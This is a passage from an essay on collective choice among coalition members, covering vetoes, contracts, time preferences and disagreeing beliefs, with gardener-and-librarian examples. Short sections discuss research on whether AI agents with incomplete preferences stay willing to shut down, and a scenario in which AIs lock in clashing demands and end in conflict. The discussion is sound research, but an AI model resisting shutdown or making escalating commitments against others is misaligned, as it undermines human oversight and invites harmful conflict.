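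But suppose the people in the second sector know only these proportions. Each has a 1/3 chance of gaining 0.2 and a 2/3 chance of losing 0.2, so each expects to lose about 0.067. They all vote against the reform, and it fails. Fernandez and Rodrik think this helps explain why businesses in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey were at first unenthusiastic about opening their economies to trade but later defended the policy.

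Uncertainty can also have the opposite effect. In their second example, 30 per cent of people gain 0.3 and 70 per cent lose 0.067. Only a third of the winners, 10 per cent of the population, know in advance that they will win. Everyone else expects to gain about 0.015 on average, so everyone votes for a reform that will make most of them worse off.

Under a unanimity rule, the first reform now fails whether or not people know who will lose, because the losers veto it if they know, and everyone in the second sector vetoes it if they don't. The second reform still passes only if people are uncertain. More generally, if members maximise expected utility and agree on the right probabilities, this kind of uncertainty can't turn unanimous acceptance into refusal, because a member that would gain in every position it might end up in also gains on average. Uncertainty can help produce agreement only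 because the losers don't know that they will lose.

Uncertainty helps more when members share it more evenly. Ciccone points out in *Resistance to Reform*, a comment on the earlier paper, that if all voters know only the overall distribution of gains and losses, a reform passes exactly when total gains exceed total losses. In the first example, everyone would then expect to gain 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the reform would pass even under a unanimity rule.

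Such an agreement also has to last after people learn whether they gained or lost. Under majority rule, the 70 per cent who lost from the second reform could repeal it. If a reform is rejected, people learn nothing new and so have no reason to reconsider it. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty favours the status quo. Ciccone replies that this doesn't follow even in their own model, because people who have already paid to change sectors may then support the reform. Under a unanimity rule, the winners can veto a repeal. But if the reform needed everyone's consent every year, the losers would end it, and members who foresaw this would expect to gain less from accepting it.

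### Contracts between pizza eaters

Members who know where their interests conflict may still be able to exchange concessions. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that a committee with vetoes, like the one in Wentworth's earlier post, misses gains that a contract could secure. Their example gives two people, John and David, these utilities:

| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
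| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive three offers to swap their pizza for a randomly chosen one, and they swap only if both prefer the new pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

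Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up one of these vetoes. The committee would then rank all five pizzas, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. But if they had many more chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni than mushroom for anchovy, David would often lose an anchovy pizza and rarely gain one.

Wentworth and Lorell therefore randomise the contract. When John and David sign, they draw lots to decide whether each concession takes effect, using probabilities that keep the overall chance of ending up with anchovy unchanged. The contract then only makes pepperoni more likely and mushroom less likely, which both prefer.

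If they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five pizzas, their chances of ending up with each pizza, out of 125, are:

| Final pizza | No contract | Only John concedes | Both concede | Randomised contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 13 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Anchovy | 21 | 28 | 19 | 21 |
| Pepperoni | 29 | 28 | 37 | 35 |
| Sausage | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 |

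Under the randomised contract, John always concedes and David concedes with probability 7/9. Each gains 6/125 = 0.048 in expected utility. If both always conceded, John would gain 0.08 and David 0.032, so they would still disagree about which contract to sign.

Wentworth and Lorell generalise the example. They call preferences *strongly incomplete* if the committee prefers one option to another but can't rank a third against either, as with pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy. They argue that a randomised contract can always improve on such preferences by shifting probability from a worse option to a better one. If no three options fit this pattern, the committee can group the options it doesn't rank against each other and number the groups from worst to best, which gives it a single utility function. Members who keep signing beneficial contracts should therefore end up acting as one utility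 maximiser.

A similar exchange could help a coalition acquire resources. The water changes the members' utilities by (+0.4, −0.05). Suppose a road through the garden would change them by (−0.05, +0.08). The member who loses from each project would veto it alone, but if the effects add up, both members would accept the two together, with changes of (+0.35, +0.03). If the water arrives first, though, the gardener may later veto the road. John is similarly tempted when someone offers anchovy in exchange for a mushroom pizza, so these contracts also need enforcement.

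Wentworth and Lorell say their argument isn't fully rigorous and describe several weaknesses. Mushroom pizza might be worth having because vegetarians will swap a sausage pizza for it, so the members should compare how useful each pizza is for getting other things as well as how it tastes. That usefulness can change as time runs out or new information arrives, so the contract may need to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking. The model's members also consider the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest this could describe a short-sighted agent whose preferences a designer, evolution or training has set in advance. They add that members with different beliefs about future offers might not find a randomised contract that suits them both, and that bargaining over the contract could break down.

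### Planning ahead without a complete ranking

Thornley objects that Wentworth and Lorell consider only a short-sighted veto rule, which compares each offer with the current pizza. He proposes that an agent compare whole sequences of trades and avoid any sequence if another available one is at least as good by every utility function and better by at least one. If an agent has a mushroom pizza and knows it can trade for anchovy and then for pepperoni, it won't keep the mushroom pizza. It needs neither a contract nor a ranking of anchovy against pepperoni. An agent that can't foresee the second offer won't know that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

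Wentworth replied that an agent may plan ahead without knowing which offers it will get. Thornley answered that the agent can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery. Suppose that after swapping mushroom for anchovy, the agent has a 0.6 chance of being able to swap again for pepperoni. By John's utilities, the first swap is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, compared with 2 for keeping the mushroom pizza. By David's, it is worth 2.4, compared with 1. The agent should therefore swap. If the chance is only 0.4, the swap is worth 1.8 by John's utilities, which is less than keeping the mushroom pizza, and 2.6 by David's, which is more. In that case, keeping the mushroom pizza isn't clearly a mistake.

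*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports Thornley with proofs about a similar rule. An agent following this rule looks ahead, considers the plans it currently finds acceptable, and avoids any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point. The proofs show that if the agent's beliefs are precise and its preferences stay the same, it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

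The article also discusses whether many such choices would gradually give the agent a complete ranking. In its example, a mule can't compare hay with water and picks one arbitrarily. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will go, but this doesn't mean it prefers hay. When an agent faces options it hadn't foreseen, its earlier choices can make it behave as if it had filled some gaps in its ranking, but the article proves that some gaps will always remain.

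Thornley's objection is convincing for a single agent with gaps in its preferences, but less so for a coalition of separate members. A single agent that has swapped mushroom for anchovy has no preference against the next swap, anchovy for pepperoni, so it can stick to its plan. In a coalition, David would lose a unit of utility from that swap, and he can veto it. The coalition therefore needs some way to hold David to the plan, even if it never completes its ranking.

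The dispute matters for AI design because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to keep agents willing to shut down. Wentworth and Lorell think their argument undermines such proposals unless designers find a way around it. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer could improve a short-sighted agent's results by completing its preferences, but points out that designers who want the preferences to stay incomplete can choose to leave them that way.

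### Commitments that clash

The ability to make binding commitments can lead agents to lock in incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a disputed resource. If verifying what the other has done takes time, both may lock in the demand before learning that the other has done the same.

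The same could happen with the spring water, even if the members keep (0.6, 0.9) as their disagreement point. Suppose the gardener makes a binding commitment to accept no less than 0.65, and the librarian commits to no less than 0.905. If the gardener gets 0.65, the librarian can get at most 0.9025, which is 0.0025 too little, so they leave the water unused. If the disagreement point were (0, 0), the same mistake would leave the site empty.

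The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, two AIs could bargain as they otherwise would, but agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one if they fail to reach a deal. They can agree to this without agreeing on what a fair division would be.

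Powell makes a similar point about disputes over things that can't be divided. Instead of fighting, the parties could draw lots with the same odds. If the gardener and the librarian drew lots for the grant instead of going to court, the librarian's expected utility would rise from 5.6 to 7 and the gardener's from 2.4 to 3. But if the gardener lost the draw, its 0.8 chance of winning in court next year would be a strong reason to reopen the dispute. Powell compares such a lottery to arbitration, which works only if it is binding.

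Making conflict less harmful may also encourage the parties to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore studies agreements in which one party's willingness to take part doesn't lead the other to raise its demands. It has not settled exactly what this requires, and it warns that AIs or their developers could rule out such agreements by making hasty commitments first.

### Dividing the gains before or after

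The members don't always need to agree on how to divide the gains from a resource before they accept it. As long as (0.6, 0.9) remains the disagreement point, they can accept the water now and argue about the pond later, because each can veto any use that would leave it worse off. Waiting also gives them time to learn what they can do with the water before either makes a binding demand.

If the gardener will be able to reopen the old shares, the librarian needs protection beforehand, such as an advance payment like the one that could settle the greenhouse dispute. Any payment worth between 0.05 and 0.4 units of utility would leave both better off with the water, even if bargaining later ended at (1, 0.85). But a member can pay only with what it already has, and in the grant dispute, even giving the librarian this year's entire grant was not enough.

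A member that expects to become stronger can also avoid a conflict now by limiting its future power. Chadefaux notes in *Bargaining over power* (2011) that states often create demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes for this reason. If the gardener could cap its chance of winning in court next year at 0.6 instead of 0.8, the most it could credibly promise the librarian would rise from 4.24 to 5.68, enough to keep the librarian out of court. The gardener could then get at least 4.32, compared with 2.4 if the librarian sued now.

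Without such protection, postponing the division can still help members agree if they all expect to gain on average, agree on the probabilities, and can't undo the acquisition once they learn who has lost. Postponement prevents agreement when a member already expects the others to use the acquisition to reduce its share, and the others can't compensate that member in advance or commit to not reducing its share.

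## Patient and impatient members: investing or consuming

Most acquisitions require a sacrifice now and bring benefits later. An impatient member may therefore oppose one that a patient member supports, even if it will benefit them equally and everyone will keep their promises. Premise 4 rules out this disagreement by assuming that all members weigh present sacrifices against later gains in the same way.

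Suppose the gardener and the librarian share 100 units of money equally, and each gets one unit of utility per unit spent. They can spend the money now or invest it and have 120 units in a year. The gardener's discount factor is 0.95, so a unit of utility next year is worth 0.95 to the gardener today. The librarian's is 0.7. Each gets 50 units of utility if they spend the money now, or 60 next year if they invest it all. Those 60 units are worth 57 today to the gardener but only 42 to the librarian, so the librarian vetoes the investment.

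A member who contributes half the investment and receives half the proceeds gains only if δR is above 1, where δ is the member's discount factor and R is the return on each unit invested. At a return of 1.2, δ must be above 0.83. The librarian would need a return above 1.43. Patience does not affect whether a member gains from a free gift, such as the neighbour's two plots.

The two discount factors correspond to yearly discount rates of about 5 and 43 per cent, and real people differ at least this much. *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2005) cites a study of a military downsizing programme that found individual rates between 0 and 70 per cent. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) reports a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries in which differences within countries accounted for 86.5 per cent of the variation in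 patience.

### Different shares at different dates

The librarian objects to waiting, so the members can agree if the librarian doesn't have to wait. Suppose the coalition gives the librarian 53 units now and invests the other 47. The gardener gets all of the 56.4 units this yields next year, which are worth about 53.6 units today to the gardener. Both members do better than if the coalition spent everything now and each got 50. Any immediate share for the librarian between 50 and about 56.1 units would leave neither worse off.

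This works because the coalition can invest part of the money. If the investment requires all 100 units, nothing is left to pay the librarian now. The librarian would want at least 71.4 units next year and the gardener at least 52.6. Together that is 124, more than the investment yields. They could still agree if the gardener had savings and paid the librarian 53 from them now. The gardener would then keep the whole 120, which is worth 114 to the gardener today.

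Gollier and Zeckhauser study the general case of a group with income to divide at every date. They show that in a Pareto optimal division, impatient members get a larger share early on and a smaller one later. How far the shares diverge depends on each member's *tolerance for consumption fluctuations*, which is high if an extra unit is worth nearly as much to the member when they have plenty as when they have little. In the example, an extra unit is always worth the same, so the librarian can take everything now and the gardener everything later. Members who dislike large swings would choose a more gradual exchange.

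Suppose the coalition instead receives 100 units every year, and each member's utility is the logarithm of what it consumes, so each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. If the members start with equal amounts, the Pareto optimal division gives them the amounts below. The last column shows the yearly return a small new investment would need for each member to want it.

| Year | Gardener | Librarian | Return both require |
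|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 21.2% |
| 1 | 57.6 | 42.4 | 18.5% |
| 5 | 82.2 | 17.8 | 10.4% |
| 10 | 95.5 | 4.5 | 6.5% |

Once the members have traded as much as they want to, they require the same return, even though the gardener is much more patient than the librarian. The gardener will have more next year than this year, so an extra unit next year is less valuable to the gardener, while the librarian will have less and so values an extra unit more. These effects exactly offset the difference in patience, because otherwise both members could gain by trading more. They therefore agree about any small investment whose inputs and proceeds they can divide freely.

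Trade can also make an acquisition unnecessary. With a steady income and no trade, the gardener would accept any small investment returning more than 5.3 per cent. But with trade, the gardener can buy later income more cheaply from the librarian, so in year 0 both would turn down an investment returning 20 per cent, though by year 1 both would accept it.

Gollier and Zeckhauser define a group's rate of impatience as the required return when income is constant. They show that it is an average of the members' rates, weighted by their tolerance for fluctuations. It falls over time if people become more tolerant as they consume more, because the patient members' rates then count for more in the average. Such a coalition gradually becomes more willing to invest, even though no member becomes more patient. But the result assumes that the coalition can redistribute income among its members and that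 they can commit to the plan at the start.

### One date for everybody

Members can't always receive their benefits at different dates. Suppose the coalition will spend its 100 units on a fountain in a shared courtyard. A fountain built now is worth 50 to each member. If the coalition invests the money first, it can build a larger one next year that is worth 60 to each. Waiting is again worth 57 to the gardener and 42 to the librarian, but they can't divide the fountain so that the librarian gets a share now and the gardener gets one next year.

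A side payment doesn't help here, because the gardener gains 7 by waiting, which is too little to cover the librarian's loss of 8. Paying next year would be worse, because the librarian discounts the payment more heavily than the gardener does. A payment could bring agreement only if the larger fountain were worth more than about 60.6 to each member.

Pakhnin explains why markets can settle only some of these disputes. Villagers who disagree about how heavily to graze a meadow can divide it into plots, and each can then decide how much to save for later. They can't do this with a fishing ground, because fish swim from one plot to another. They could trade fishing quotas, but they would still have to agree on the total catch. The members of a coalition face the same difficulty with anything they must use together.

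### Plans that the coalition later reverses

If the members can't agree on a date, they might give each member a fixed weight and choose the option with the highest weighted sum of utilities. With equal weights, building the fountain now scores 50 + 50 = 100, and waiting scores 57 + 42 = 99, so the coalition builds now.

But suppose the coalition is planning now for money that will arrive next year. Building as soon as the money arrives scores 47.5 + 35 = 82.5. Investing it for a further year scores 54.15 + 29.4 = 83.55, so the coalition plans to wait. When the money arrives, the scores are 100 and 99 again, and the coalition builds the smaller fountain. The coalition reverses its plan, though neither member has changed its mind, because the librarian discounts the future so heavily that its preferences count for little in distant decisions and for more as the decisions approach.

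Expecting the reversal can also stop the coalition from acquiring a resource today. Suppose the larger fountain needs a special pump. The coalition might buy one now if it expected to keep to its plan, but it won't if it foresees the reversal, because it would never use the pump.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that this pattern, which economists call *present bias*, arises whenever a group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities and gives positive weight to members with different discount factors. They assume that members consume the same things and value them the same way at any given date. They also apply the result to a single person with several motives. A person who keeps postponing investments may therefore have both patient and impatient motives, each consistent over time, although a single motive with present bias would produce the same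 behaviour.

The coalition could try to avoid reversals by always using a compromise discount factor, such as the average. Jackson and Yariv show that it would then sometimes reject a plan that every member favours. In their example, one member cares only about the present, and another gives every year equal weight. A plan adds 1 unit to their common consumption now, takes away 6 next year and adds 6 the year after. The first member gains 1, and so does the second, because 1 − 6 + 6 = 1. But with the average discount factor of 1/2, the plan's total value is 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5, so the coalition would reject it.

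Their main theorem generalises the example to rules that give the coalition a single utility function, respect unanimous preferences, and never change the ranking of two plans when both are postponed by the same time. If all members have different discount factors, every such rule is dictatorial, meaning that the coalition's ranking is that of one member. In an earlier abstract, *Collective Time Preferences*, they infer from a similar theorem that a single decision maker with several "personalities" must be inconsistent over time.

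A different problem with majority voting is that the outcome can depend on the order in which the coalition takes the votes. This can happen if the coalition gains a third member with a discount factor of 1/2 and considers a second plan that changes consumption by +2, −6 and +3. The member who cares only about the present and the most patient member both prefer the first plan to no plan. The present-minded member and the new one prefer the second plan to the first, but the new member and the most patient one prefer no plan to the second. Each option therefore loses a majority vote to one of the others.

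A unanimity rule avoids both reversals and cycles. Each member ranks two plans the same way no matter how far in the future they are, so a member who vetoes waiting for the fountain would also have vetoed it a year earlier. The theorem doesn't exclude this rule, because the rule doesn't give the coalition a single utility function and leaves many plans unranked. However, one impatient member can make the coalition miss a large return.

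### Weights that change with time

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that a weighted coalition can keep to its plans without a dictator. Jackson and Yariv assume that the coalition ranks future plans in the same way every year. If it can change its members' weights instead, it will keep to its plans as long as member i's weight in year t is proportional to

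wᵢ × δᵢᵗ,

where wᵢ is the member's weight at the start. With equal weights at first, the gardener's weight rises to 0.576 after one year and 0.955 after ten. When the money for the fountain arrives next year, waiting scores about 50.6 and building at once scores 50, so the coalition waits as it had planned.

The librarian loses influence under this arrangement and may later want its original weight back. Millner and Heal defend the change with an example in which twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ten years later, Ada has spent much more than Bertha. A planner who still gave the twins equal weight and looked only at the future would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Millner and Heal think most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her money. The changing weights account for this because they are equivalent to adding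 up each person's utility from the date of the inheritance.

The same problem threatens the deal in which the librarian takes 53 units now. If the coalition divides the 56.4 units equally next year, the gardener will get only 28.2, worth 26.8 today. A gardener who expects this will veto the investment, just as the librarian vetoed the spring water when it couldn't trust the gardener's promise.

Millner and Heal think fixed weights may describe some groups better, such as a nation whose successive generations decide how much oil to extract. Each generation has its own patient and impatient citizens, who have no reason to give up influence because of what their predecessors consumed. A coalition that regularly replaces its members may also have fixed weights, in which case its early members can't rely on later ones to complete a long investment.

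Experiments give limited evidence about which of these descriptions is right. Jackson and Yariv asked people to choose payments on behalf of others, using tokens of different colours to represent different dates. Three-quarters of the people who chose showed present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent. Millner and Heal object that nobody in the experiment could reverse an earlier plan. A proper test would carry out the first stage of the chosen plan and then ask the person to choose again. The experiment does show that people who choose for a mixed group rarely apply one discount factor at every date.

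Separate shares don't remove the underlying difficulty. Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, looks for group rankings that respect unanimity, ignore past consumption and never lead the group to reverse a plan. Such a ranking exists only if each member's utility is additive and the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. If the ranking must also stay the same when all plans are postponed equally, the members must share one constant discount rate. Pakhnin explains that Zuber lets each person have a separate stream of consumption. Trade can therefore bring the gardener and the librarian to agree about each investment, but the return they require will still change from year to year, as in the table.

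### Who ends up with the capital

According to Pakhnin, the economist Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that in a society whose members differed in patience, the most patient would in the long run own all the capital and everyone else would consume only enough to live on. Becker's *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980) made part of this precise for an economy in which people can save but can't borrow. In the steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital, and the others live on their wages.

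Returns fall as capital accumulates, and the gardener keeps saving until the gross return falls to 1/0.95, a net return of about 5.3 per cent. At that return, a unit that the librarian saves is worth only 0.7/0.95 ≈ 0.74 to it today, so the librarian spends its capital instead. Mitra and Sorger (2013) prove the stronger result that, in a continuous-time version of the model, the most patient household owns everything after a finite time, whatever the starting distribution.

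If people can also borrow against future wages, the less patient do even worse in the end. Pakhnin describes a 1982 result by Truman Bewley in which the less patient borrow to consume more early on, and repaying the debt drives their later consumption towards zero. This happens however small the difference in patience, but it may be slow. With logarithmic utility and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, the ratio between the two members' consumption takes about 66 years to double.

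The result also depends on whether new people join the economy. Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* finds that less patient people may keep some capital permanently if new people keep arriving without capital. The result doesn't apply to things that members must consume together. The librarian can't sell its future enjoyment of the fountain to the gardener, so the librarian will enjoy the fountain for as long as the gardener does.

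If members hold separate shares, a series of trades that each member welcomes can leave the patient gardener with nearly everything. If control follows ownership, the coalition will then invest almost as readily as the gardener would alone. But if the librarian keeps its veto after spending its share, it has little to lose by blocking further investments and can demand resources in return for its consent. A gardener who foresees this has less reason to save.

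## Agreement that rests on incompatible beliefs

Just as an impatient member can veto an investment, a pessimistic member can veto an acquisition that an optimistic one wants. Premise 5, that members share beliefs about what an acquisition will bring, rules this out. But differences in belief can also lead members to agree on an acquisition they have good reason to refuse.

Suppose the coalition can buy an estate that nobody has surveyed. The council allows only gardens on good soil and only libraries on rocky ground, so the estate is worth 20 to the gardener and nothing to the librarian if the soil is good, and the reverse if it is rocky. Each member would pay 10 towards the price, so whichever one can build would gain 10 and the other would lose 10. The gardener gives good soil a probability of 0.8, and the librarian gives rocky ground a probability of 0.8. Each therefore expects to gain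 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and neither objects.

If the gardener and the librarian shared a single probability p of good soil, the gardener would expect 20p − 10 and the librarian 10 − 20p. These add up to zero, so at most one of them would expect to gain. With their differing beliefs, both expect to gain 5 even if the seller charges each of them a fee of 1, although together they are certain to lose 2. Without the fee, each expects to gain 6, and both would refuse a free survey before the purchase because either result would make one of them veto the purchase. A member choosing alone would never expect free information to be harmful.

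### Opposite reasons for the same choice

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses the term *spurious unanimity* for cases where people agree on a choice for conflicting reasons. In his example, an international organisation offers to pay for a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away their old way of life. The rest want it because they expect only a little extra traffic, which would make life more convenient and leave their traditions intact. Mongin argues that the organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to fund the bridge.

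He argues that anyone who decides on behalf of a group needs reasons, and that a bare preference is not a reason. If the decision-maker may draw only on the members' own reasons, and those reasons conflict, the decision-maker has no basis for choosing. This doesn't show that the bridge is a bad idea.

Mongin's formal version has two outcomes, c and c′, and an event E. Members compare getting c if E happens and c′ if it doesn't with the reverse arrangement. A member with probability P and utility function U prefers the first arrangement by

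(2P(E) − 1) × (U(c) − U(c′)).

Let E be good soil and c be the outcome that favours the gardener. Both factors are then positive for the gardener and negative for the librarian, so their product is positive for both.

The members' beliefs don't have to be far apart. Suppose the gardener gives good soil a probability of 0.7 and the librarian gives it 0.6. They can bet on whether the soil is good and a random draw with a 3/4 chance of success also succeeds. The gardener gives this a probability of 0.525 and the librarian 0.45, so they are willing to take opposite sides. Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, such cases exist whenever two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

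Mongin also thinks unanimity can be spurious even when nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make life more convenient. "Cynics" who want only the destruction and "sentimentalists" who want only the convenience might still both support it. This could undermine the whole argument about resources, since the gardener and the librarian always want land for different reasons. But the gardener doesn't mind libraries, whereas each of Mongin's groups dislikes the effect the other wants. Even so, both groups will get exactly what they expect from the bridge, so the objection is weaker there than for the estate, where the two members' probabilities can't both be right.

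### The duel

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. If a gentleman thinks he will win with probability p, his expected utility from the duel is 6p − 5, so he will fight only if p is above 5/6. Each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win, so both prefer to fight. Whoever wins, one gains 1 and the other loses 5.

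Gilboa and colleagues respond with a *restricted Pareto condition*, which requires the group to be indifferent between two alternatives if all members are indifferent between them and agree on the probability of every outcome of each. They prove that a group satisfies this condition exactly when its probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1, and its utility function is a weighted sum of their utility functions. The two sets of weights may differ, and ensuring that they are positive requires further conditions.

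With equal weights, the coalition gives good soil a probability of 0.5. It is indifferent to the estate at the original price and refuses it if the seller charges any fee. It also prefers no duel to the duel. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society shouldn't use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that the gentlemen shouldn't fight.

### One belief for the whole coalition

A coalition might instead try to respect every agreement, including spurious ones, while still acting on a single probability p and a single weighted sum of utilities. Let w be the gardener's weight and 1 − w the librarian's, and let the seller's fee be f for each member. Both members want the estate at any fee below 6. The coalition values it at

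(2w − 1)(20p − 10) − f.

Both members put the probability of good soil between 0.2 and 0.8. The coalition's probability must also fall in this range, or the coalition will go against both of them on deals where they gain or lose together. The product can then be at most 6, and it reaches 6 only if the coalition completely copies either the gardener, with w = 1 and p = 0.8, or the librarian. Any other coalition will turn down some deal that both members want.

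Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser, and later Mongin, proved general versions of this result, in which respecting unanimity leads to dictatorship if members' beliefs differ. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) note that restricting which agreements the group must respect can solve the problem. Making the group's preferences more flexible helps less. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves that the group still has to ignore some members unless there is a probability distribution that all members consider most plausible, which the gardener and the librarian do not have.

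Members may also be unsure of their own probabilities. Suppose the gardener puts the probability of good soil between 0.4 and 0.8, and the librarian puts it between 0.2 and 0.6. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarises a relevant 2016 result by Danan and colleagues. Under a weakened Pareto principle, the coalition's range must lie within the span of its members' ranges, here from 0.2 to 0.8. The coalition could satisfy this by settling on exactly 0.5.

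*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) derives a complementary requirement from a related principle. Whenever one probability is picked from each member's range, the coalition's range must include some weighted average of those probabilities. Both members consider 0.4 possible, and the only average of 0.4 and 0.4 is 0.4, so the coalition must consider it possible too. The same holds for every probability from 0.4 to 0.6. The coalition can't settle on exactly 0.5, because that would exclude other probabilities that both members consider possible.

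### A belief under which everyone gains

The restricted Pareto condition does not apply to most real acquisitions, because members seldom agree on every probability. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test for deals between members who disagree. A deal passes if every member it affects prefers it under their own beliefs, and if they would all prefer it under at least one common probability distribution, which none of them has to believe. The estate fails the test because no single probability lets both members expect a gain.

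Suppose the coalition can buy a marsh for 2 units from each member. The marsh will be worth 12 to each if engineers can drain it and nothing otherwise, so each member will either gain 10 or lose 2. The gardener thinks the probability of success is 0.8 and expects to gain 7.6, while the librarian thinks it is 0.2 and expects to gain 0.4. They disagree as sharply as they did about the estate, but both would expect to gain under any shared probability above 1/6, so the purchase passes.

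Gilboa and colleagues show how to apply the test without knowing anyone's beliefs. A shared belief under which every member expects to gain exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the members, the weighted sum of their gains is positive in at least one possible state of the world. The estate fails because equal weights give a sum of zero whatever the soil is like. The marsh passes because the sum is 10 if drainage succeeds, whatever the weights. They also prove that pure bets always fail the test. If the members' wealth doesn't depend on the uncertain event, and a deal only moves money between them, their total wealth cannot rise, so no shared belief lets everyone expect more.

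The result can depend on remote possibilities, though. Suppose somebody adds a third possibility, that the estate contains gold, which would give each member a gain of 50. Neither member believes this, but if both gave gold a probability of 1/2, both would expect to gain, so the estate now passes the test. Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong avoid this by considering only the members' actual beliefs and averages of them. Gilboa and colleagues answer that if members disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and then all of them might be. That is a good reason to doubt the members' probabilities, but the test's result still depends on which possibilities somebody chooses to list.

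Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may also be too narrow for members who face ambiguity and so don't act on a single probability.

### Consent and different evidence

One defence of spurious agreements is that bets are voluntary. If the gardener and the librarian each know what the other believes and pay for the estate from their own shares, anyone who blocks the purchase is overriding two informed people. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this view but don't share it. They argue that it doesn't apply to institutions such as pension funds, which bet with other people's money. By the same reasoning, a coalition has less right to make such bets if its members represent people who never agreed to them.

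Another defence is that members may have different evidence. If the gardener has dug test holes and found good soil, blocking the purchase would stop the gardener from using that knowledge. But the librarian would veto the purchase on hearing about the holes, so the gardener has a reason not to mention them.

When members have private evidence, even an opinion they all share can be misleading. Mongin imagines an urn in which, say, one ball in ten is white. Two people each privately draw a ball and put it back, then estimate the probability that the number of white balls drawn was even. A person who drew white thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the other did too, and so answers 0.1. If both answer 0.1, any weighted average of their answers is also 0.1. But anyone who hears both answers, including the two people themselves, can work out that both drew white, so the number is two and the correct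 probability is 1.

The restricted Pareto condition has the same weakness. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that it can force a group to follow a unanimous preference that all the members would abandon after pooling their private information. Mongin relates the urn to a theorem by Robert Aumann. If two people start from the same probabilities, and their updated probabilities are common knowledge between them, those updated probabilities must be equal. A disagreement that continues after open discussion must therefore come from something other than private information, such as different starting assumptions. The argument from evidence is mainly a reason for members to share what they know before they buy anything.

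### Weight for the better predictor

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) assumes that two parties disagree and asks what they would want from a machine that acts for both. The parties could be nations that jointly own a powerful AI system or a couple with a household robot. Each has its own utility function and beliefs, and each knows what the other believes.

Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal, with each party judging by its own beliefs, if and only if there are starting weights w₁ and w₂, neither negative, such that the machine always chooses an action a that maximises

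w₁P₁(o)E₁(u₁ | o, a) + w₂P₂(o)E₂(u₂ | o, a).

Here o is everything the machine has observed so far, and Pᵢ(o) is the probability party i's beliefs assigned to those observations, given the machine's earlier actions. Eᵢ(uᵢ | o, a) is party i's expected utility from action a according to its own beliefs, so the machine never needs a compromise belief. The machine also multiplies each party's weight by Pᵢ(o), which measures how well that party predicted the observations.

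Because the machine can randomise between policies, the achievable pairs of expected utilities form a convex set, and every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum w₁E₁(u₁) + w₂E₂(u₂). Each party's expected utility is the sum, over possible observations o, of Pᵢ(o) times the utility the party expects after o. The machine maximises the total by maximising the part for each observation, where party i has weight wᵢPᵢ(o). If the parties share all their beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are equal, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

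In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them and half a cake is worth 20. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 27, compared with 20 from sharing. No fixed weighting of their utilities can do as well for both. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, compare this to two people betting $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The year doesn't affect anything else they do, but whoever holds the stakes has to find it out to settle the bet.

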